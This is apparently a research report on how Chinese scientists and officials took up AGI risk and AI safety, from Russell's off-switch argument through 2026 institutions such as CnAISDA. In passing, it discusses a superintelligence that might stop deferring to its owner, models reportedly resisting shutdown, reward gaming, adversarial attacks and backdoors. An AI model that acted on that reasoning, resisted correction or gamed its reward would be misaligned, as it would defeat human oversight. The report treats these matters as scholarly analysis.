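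For example, if the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and asking first is worth 6. The machine then has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even if it isn't conscious or kind.

In this example, asking the owner is worth more than acting only if the owner is right more than 60% of the time. A machine that understood the world much better than its owner might decide that the owner fell short of this, and once it was certain that its plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking. Russell's idea is therefore a more promising way to build an obedient machine than Asimov's rules, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of a superintelligence that has good grounds to trust itself more than us.

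Russell's argument suited the Chinese debate because it assumes only that a machine has an objective and the ability to pursue it. This avoided the question of whether machines can have minds, on which the debate kept getting stuck. Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun had argued that a machine without a mind was only a tool, and Zhou had defined strong AI as conscious.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* makes the same case for general readers. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, the chair of BAAI, both endorsed the Chinese translation. Zhang, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, also held a public dialogue with Russell about the book and AGI safety at one of China's leading AI conferences.

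The endorsement carries some weight because these two men ran an institute that was trying to build general AI, though scientists recommend many books they don't act on. Hannas and colleagues report that BAAI meant Wudao 2.0, its 2021 large language model, to help machines "think like humans" and move towards general AI. The dialogue is better evidence than the endorsement, since Zhang chose to discuss the safety of AGI before an audience of people who might build it. But the dialogue doesn't show that BAAI adopted Russell's method, and Wudao was a conventional system trained on a fixed objective.

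### Concordia's lectures

Concordia, the Beijing AI safety organisation, brought in ideas from abroad more systematically. Around 2022 it ran what it called China's first lecture series on AI alignment. There were at least six speakers, all from Western countries:

- Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind
- Max Tegmark, the physicist who wrote *Life 3.0*
- David Krueger, then at Cambridge
- Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI
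- Brian Christian, the author of a popular book on alignment
- Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley

To publicise the lectures, Concordia translated a number of works on alignment into Chinese.

Christiano and Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Gao Wen and Huang's group had barely used. Having Christiano and Steinhardt in the series probably made it more useful to future researchers than anything in the 2021 paper.

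It isn't known how many people attended, or whether they were students, professors or people who already agreed with the speakers. The best-known speakers were all based abroad, which shows that expertise in the subject was concentrated there. A 2022 series on machine translation or computer vision would hardly have needed to look abroad for all of its best-known speakers.

### Andrew Yao

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the Turing Award winner, was probably the most respected scientist in China to raise the subject in these years. He returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities and set up the "Yao Class", a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. Sheehan says that Yao referred to AI safety in public talks from about 2020, but doesn't name or quote any of them. Sheehan also says that Yao spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023.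 The dated statements usually cited are all from that year or later, so they aren't evidence of how strongly he felt in 2020.

Russell's visit may have contributed to Yao's interest in safety. Russell gave his 2019 lecture at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, where Yao is dean according to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Yao began to mention safety within about a year. But nothing shows that he attended the lecture or that it changed his mind, and with his contacts he could have come across the argument in many other ways.

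### Zhang Bo at Wuzhen

Zhang Bo's remarks are better documented. He spoke on 10 November 2022, less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, at a forum on AI and digital ethics at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to *Experts*, a report for China Daily (Cui, 2022), he said people had believed machines would become a threat only when AI came close to human ability or surpassed it, but "we've started to lose control sooner than expected". The blunter translation in Logogram reads "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

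Zhang was warning about neural networks already in use, which break easily and in ways their makers can't predict, though out of context his remarks could be mistaken for an early alarm about superintelligence. He told the forum that these networks' algorithms were not safe, trustworthy or reliable, and that a system under attack might act destructively.

A neural network may receive a picture as 150,000 numbers. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "dog". An attacker can change every number by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score, and a person will see no difference. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average, but together they lower it by 15, which may be enough to make the network classify the picture as something other than a dog. Real networks have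 many layers, but they have the same kind of weakness.

The designers of such a system have lost control in the sense that they can't guarantee what it will do. The system isn't resisting them, and it doesn't need a plan or much intelligence for that to happen. This explains why Zhang could say that control had been lost while machines were still so limited. It also fits Logogram's report that even before ChatGPT he called these problems an immediate worry rather than a long-term one.

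Zhang had made this complaint part of a three-generation history of AI. The first generation ran on hand-written rules and was rigid and limited. The second learns from data but lacks robustness, controllability and explainability. He wanted a third generation to fix those faults by combining knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power. He was also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gave him some incentive to stress how vulnerable they were.

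At Wuzhen he did call for precautions against losing control of machines and "potentially sentient robots", in case science fiction came true, according to Cui. But his examples were deepfakes, biased or inaccurate output, and attacks. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He proposed scientific assessment during development, close monitoring, legal penalties for deliberate misuse, and plans for putting things right after an accident. He also wanted to leave the AI industry free to develop.

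Zhang's point still has some bearing on superintelligence, because if engineers can't guarantee how a simple network will behave, they have even less reason to be confident about a far more capable one built the same way. But fixing brittleness would not by itself prevent the loss of control that Jiang feared and the 2021 paper described as a danger. A machine that recognised every picture correctly and withstood every attack could still pursue the wrong goal, and its reliability would then make it harder to stop.

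### What Chinese safety researchers studied

In February 2022, a Concordia analyst said at Stanford that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than specification, which is more closely related to alignment.

A delivery robot can illustrate the three subjects. Robustness is about whether it still finds the door in heavy rain, and interpretability is about why it chose a particular route. Specification is about whether its goal is what people want. If it earns points for every parcel it drops off, for example, it may learn to pick up the same parcel and drop it off again. Robustness and interpretability are useful whatever the goal is. They also matter to companies that sell face recognition or driverless cars, which may be why they attracted more people than specification did.

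The analyst gave no count and worked for an organisation that wanted more alignment research. Some later evidence supports the claim. A reader of Logogram searched CSET's map of scientific papers for groups of AI safety research in which more than 10% of the papers were Chinese, and found only eight. The reader listed three on attacks and hidden "backdoors", one on explainability, one on safe reinforcement learning and a borderline case on driverless cars. This is a rough check at best, because the search dates from well after 2022 and appears in a blog comment.

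### CSET's study of "general AI"

Far more work went into making AI general. In July 2022, Hannas and colleagues published the fullest attempt to trace it. They searched Chinese-language websites, news, journals and conference programmes for organisations that did relevant research or said they were pursuing general AI. They described about 30 organisations, divided among three routes: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired research and brain-computer interfaces.

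The mainstream group includes Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. A Tencent vice president called AGI the "ultimate goal", and Alibaba wanted its model M6 to become the world's leading AGI model. Huawei's five-year investment plan assumed that it would achieve general AI by 2030, after which AI would improve itself into superintelligence. Huawei was thus treating as a milestone something very similar to the intelligence explosion whose default result, according to the 2021 paper, was catastrophe. Zhu Songchun, who had mocked the fear of superintelligence in 2017, now led the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which planned to employ a thousand researchers.

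CSET's team also surveyed two groups of Chinese AI researchers in 2020. Of the researchers surveyed, 74% said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, including 83% of specialists in that approach. Researchers in other areas of AI split evenly between expecting AGI within five to ten years and expecting it later.

The study has incomplete grant figures for one public funder, the National Natural Science Foundation. For projects linking AI and the brain, the foundation gave 69 grants worth $8.1 million in 2018 and 49 worth $5.6 million in 2019. These totals exclude two unusually large awards for brain mapping, one of which was worth $10.2 million.

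These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Hannas and colleagues use "general AI" for any broadly capable software that can work on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it comes near human ability. Several of the 30 organisations are neuroscience institutes that map brains and may never build an AI system. The list is incomplete, and the team says it may have missed something important. The team was also arguing for a permanent American operation, with a staff of eleven, to monitor Chinese technology, and a long list of ambitious laboratories helped that argument.

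The study also did not count safety research, so it can't give a ratio of safety work to other work. Its descriptions of the ten mainstream organisations mention safety or trustworthiness as a research subject only twice, for a laboratory at Baidu and an academy at the retailer JD.com. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the team was looking for something else. The study's search terms would also have worked poorly for finding Chinese writing on AGI risk. The list translates "intelligence explosion" as 知识爆炸 ("knowledge explosion"), where Chinese authors would normally write 智能爆炸.

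The study also quotes 11 Chinese experts on general AI, including Gao, Huang, Tan Tieniu and Zhu, none of whom calls for delay in the quoted passages. In 2019 Huang described superintelligence as an "evolutionary trend" and said that human limitations should not restrict technological development. Zeng, whom the team had expected to oppose general AI, supported it partly for safety reasons. He argued in January 2019 that a narrow system is risky because it will meet situations its designers didn't foresee, and that some general ability might help it cope. This is a reasonable answer to the brittleness that Zhang described at Wuzhen. However, the same ability would also help a system resist its operators' attempts to stop it, if it ever had a reason to do so.

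## What carried over after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Chinese scientists had signed international warnings about the risk of human extinction from AI, and Xi Jinping had called for AI to stay under human control. If the earlier writing mattered, it should have affected who spoke about these risks after ChatGPT, what words officials chose and which institutions they built.

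### Who spoke up in 2023

Many of the Chinese warnings that people now cite came from four events in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 10 June BAAI's annual conference included a full-day forum on safety and alignment, which Concordia co-hosted. In October Chinese and Western scientists held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety.

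Zeng Yi signed both the letter and the statement, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) is an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* lists Andrew Yao and Huang Tiejun among the speakers in June. According to Sheehan, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the October meeting. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu, among the conveners of the dialogues.

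The table adds some prominent people who spoke elsewhere in 2023 or early 2024.

| Person | In 2023 or early 2024 | Before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Signed the letter and the statement; addressed the UN Security Council | Led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles; ran a survey on strong AI |
| Huang Tiejun | Spoke at the June forum | Wrote about machines surpassing people from 2015; co-wrote the 2021 paper |
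| Gao Wen | Wrote two articles for Party newspapers | Co-wrote the 2021 paper |
| Zhu Songchun | Warned political advisers about loss of control | Mocked the fear in 2017, but proposed teaching robots human values |
| Andrew Yao | Spoke at the June forum; joined the October dialogue | Mentioned safety in talks from about 2020 |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Backed a minimum level of company resources for safety | Endorsed Stuart Russell's book and discussed it with him in public |
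| Xue Lan | Co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks | Chaired the expert committee; no known writing of his own on AGI risk |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Helped convene the dialogues | Nothing known |
| Robin Li, head of Baidu | Warned against losing control of advanced AI | Proposed AI ethics rules in 2019; nothing known on loss of control |

Four of these nine people had written about the subject before ChatGPT, and two more had discussed it in public. The table exaggerates the continuity because famous people leave more records. Many lesser-known Chinese academics and executives also signed the 2023 statements, and some of them had probably never written about AGI.

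Several of the early authors became more worried, or at least said so more plainly. In 2015 Huang had hoped that a super brain might be less narrow-minded than humanity. At the June forum he said people would find it hard to control something more intelligent than themselves, and that they knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. The clause Zeng drafted in 2019 mentioned only "potential risks". He later told the Security Council that "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that a solution might take decades.

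The audience for these warnings changed even more than their content. In 2021 Gao co-wrote his warning for an engineering journal. In November and December 2023 he wrote for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, where he said AGI could lead to human extinction and called for alignment. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. At the same conference Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

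Some of the bluntest early writers, including Jiang Xiaoyuan, Zhao Tingyang and Zhou Zhihua, do not appear in Carnegie's two accounts of the surge. The scientists who became prominent after 2023 mostly led institutions and knew foreign researchers. The early writings were a poor guide to who would lead the later debate unless one also considered the writers' professional positions.

### "Always under human control"

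Of the statements in the early official texts, the 2021 norms' call for AI to remain under human control has spread most widely. Chinese diplomats were using similar language before ChatGPT. On 16 November 2022, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Wang reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (2022). AGORA's summary, in *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), says the paper emphasises human control in research and development. The summary is machine-written and no editor had checked it, so the position paper's wording may differ.

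Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that "R&D entities" should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", make AI more explainable and predictable, and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The 2021 norms had included human control among users' rights, and the initiative made it a duty of developers. Assigning this duty to developers addresses the danger of losing control much better, because users can't restrain a system that is beyond its developers' control.

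Sheehan writes that the initiative "echoed" the norms. He infers this from the similar wording and cites no drafting record. The evidence is stronger for a link to the committee's other document, the 2019 principles. The initiative's Chinese text repeats two clauses from the first principle word for word. One makes humanity's common well-being the goal of AI development (以增进人类共同福祉为目标), and the other makes social safety and respect for human rights and interests its precondition (以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提).

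Chinese officials share many stock phrases, so one match could be a coincidence, but a match of two long clauses in the same order is much less likely to be one. The drafters almost certainly used the 2019 principles or a later document that had copied them, so they probably also knew the same committee's 2021 norms. But the claim that the sentence on human control came from those norms is still an undocumented inference.

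Arms control is another possible source. AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) summarises a Chinese paper from December 2021 that emphasises human oversight of military AI. The 2022 paper on ethics also went to a meeting about weapons, so Xi's drafters could have taken the idea from diplomats, from the expert committee or from both. The two groups had some contact. A week after the 2022 paper, Zeng, who sat on the committee, wrote approvingly of it in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022), though his article doesn't show that he helped to write it.

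In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang plainly meant humanity as a whole, which was not clear in the norms. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about human control and red lines that AI must not cross.

Xi returned to the phrase at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In his closing remarks, he added that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". A Politburo study session in April 2025 had already asked for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response.

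Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She still doubts that it shows a concern about alignment. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI.

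Xi referred to his own 2023 initiative and did not mention the committee's 2019 or 2021 documents. By then, the phrase was associated with him, and Chinese officials did not need to attribute it to a ministry's advisers.

Texts from autumn 2026 also make little use of the early documents. MIRI's list of encouraging Chinese statements, updated on 13 October, opens with the 2017 plan, but every dated statement on it comes from 2023 or later. The list omits the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. MIRI wanted to show that China had long been willing to cooperate, so it had good reason to cite both documents if it thought they would help.

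The list does include a passage from the third edition of TC260's AI safety framework, published in September 2026. In it, the standards committee warns of a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" and asks whether AI's development may exceed human control. One of the committee's working groups had raised the worry about self-improvement in 2019, but by 2026 the committee could also cite industry reports of actual models resisting shutdown.

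### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to the concerns of "a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s".

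Most of the steps toward a Chinese AI safety institute came after ChatGPT. China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where two governments announced the first such institutes. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. The next month the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become China's institute, and in September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national network.

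Two of the seven members of the old expert committee, its chairman Xue Lan and Zeng, helped to build the association. Two more were linked to it through its member institutions. Huang had led BAAI, and Zhou Bowen, the committee member from JD.com, was director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory by July 2024. In his first public appearance as director, Zhou argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

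The overlap suggests that the committee gave some later advocates experience and access to officials, though it doesn't show that the committee planned this. Other founders became involved in different ways. Yao was never on DigiChina's list of members, and Fu Ying, who announced the association, was a former vice foreign minister. She had led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, but their call for AI to be safe and "controllable" had the usual ambiguity.

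The association's launch document is far more explicit than any Chinese official text from before 2023. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version names the same risks but calls only for early warning, without mentioning thresholds. The association's English name also puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order, which Singer and colleagues think may reflect the interests of the two audiences.

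In mid-2025 the association had no apparent staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test AI models. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The scientists' concerns seem genuine, but the association is weaker evidence that the state shared them.

### Counting before and after

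Measuring the surge fairly would mean running the same search on Chinese publications from before and after ChatGPT's release. None of the well-known counts does this. Concordia's monthly paper counts begin five months after the release, too late for the comparison.

Concordia's count of research groups is also hard to compare over time. It listed 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, but it had raised the standard for inclusion by requiring each group to have at least one senior researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three relevant papers. Concordia dropped five groups, merged two and added four. The fall therefore doesn't mean that interest declined, and neither number is a count of the groups that existed in 2021.

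The choice of search terms could create much of the apparent growth. A search for "value alignment" (价值对齐) would miss the 2021 paper, and a search for AGI under its later name (通用人工智能) would miss many early texts that say "strong AI" (强人工智能). A better search would combine both names with *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), "loss of control" (失控) and the older phrases about values. Someone would then have to read the results to remove the many papers about hacking that *anquan* would bring in. The total would also need to be divided by the number of Chinese AI papers, because research on large language models grew very quickly after ChatGPT, and safety papers would have multiplied even if their share had stayed the same.

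In 2022 and 2023, the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited work on poisoned data, hidden backdoors and adversarial attacks. This focus fits the 2022 complaint by Concordia's analyst that Chinese safety research concentrated on robustness. In the months before May 2024, the foundation invited its first projects on value alignment, as part of a small call worth 3 million yuan, or about $400,000.

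Alibaba and Tencent published reports in December 2023 and January 2024 that examined the risks of advanced AI at some length. Concordia knew of no earlier major report of this kind from a Chinese AI company. Starting in late 2024, seventeen companies signed safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance.

A count of documents that mention AGI would also be misleading because many of them promote it. Attention to AGI was growing quickly, but much of it had nothing to do with danger. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes how local governments began supporting AGI in 2020, when the city of Beijing backed Zhu Songchun's institute. In May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, the city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI". A competition in Anhui province that winter attracted more than 300 project teams, and winners could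 receive financing.

Johnson takes this argument too far when he says that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo presupposed an ambition to build AGI, although Xi didn't use the term. Reading a fear of AGI into the word "controllable" is the same kind of mistake.

### Three explanations for the surge

Public statements multiplied within months of ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT is the best explanation for the timing. By late 2022 the Beijing AI Principles were more than three years old and the 2021 paper had been out for over a year, yet the subject was still marginal. A 2023 report from Tsinghua's security centre says ChatGPT's sudden fame set off heated discussion of AI's risks, though the report is mostly about military uses.

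In 2015, William Yang Wang sought to reassure readers by pointing out that machines translated badly and could not reason. After ChatGPT, this argument was clearly out of date. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group similarly writes in DigiChina that Chinese government decision-makers treated the safety of advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention as those models approached the frontier.

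ChatGPT did not resist shutdown or threaten anyone's survival, so its release can't explain why people talked about those dangers in particular. Zeng doubted that systems like it were intelligent at all, but he also warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Foreign researchers supplied much of this content and most of the occasions for discussing it. The pause letter and the extinction statement were American, and the summit that prompted the creation of a Chinese safety institute was British. Sheehan says Chinese technical papers often built on work from Western universities. In joint statements, participants in the dialogues asked governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. Concordia says people in China had hardly discussed any minimum share before then. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later supported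 minimums of between 10% and 20% for companies.

The government also had reasons to join this debate that didn't depend on fear of AI. Chinese officials worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing the Bletchley declaration placed no new requirements on China. That worry is a poor explanation for why Yao helped convene the scientists' dialogues and repeated his warnings to audiences in China.

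Earlier Chinese work explains the smallest part of the surge, because there was so little of it. But it helps explain how quickly some people and institutions responded. BAAI could hold a full day of alignment talks six months after ChatGPT partly because Huang already took the subject seriously, BAAI's chair had debated it with Russell, and Concordia had run a lecture series with Western researchers the year before.

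Much of this earlier work responded to foreign ideas. Huang and Gao's paper relied on Bostrom, and Concordia's lecturers came from abroad. The Western debate had been reaching China for years before 2023, so it is hard to separate its influence after ChatGPT from the growth of ideas Chinese researchers had already borrowed. The clearest domestic carryover is in the wording of Xi's initiative, which repeats two clauses that a Chinese committee had published more than three years before ChatGPT.
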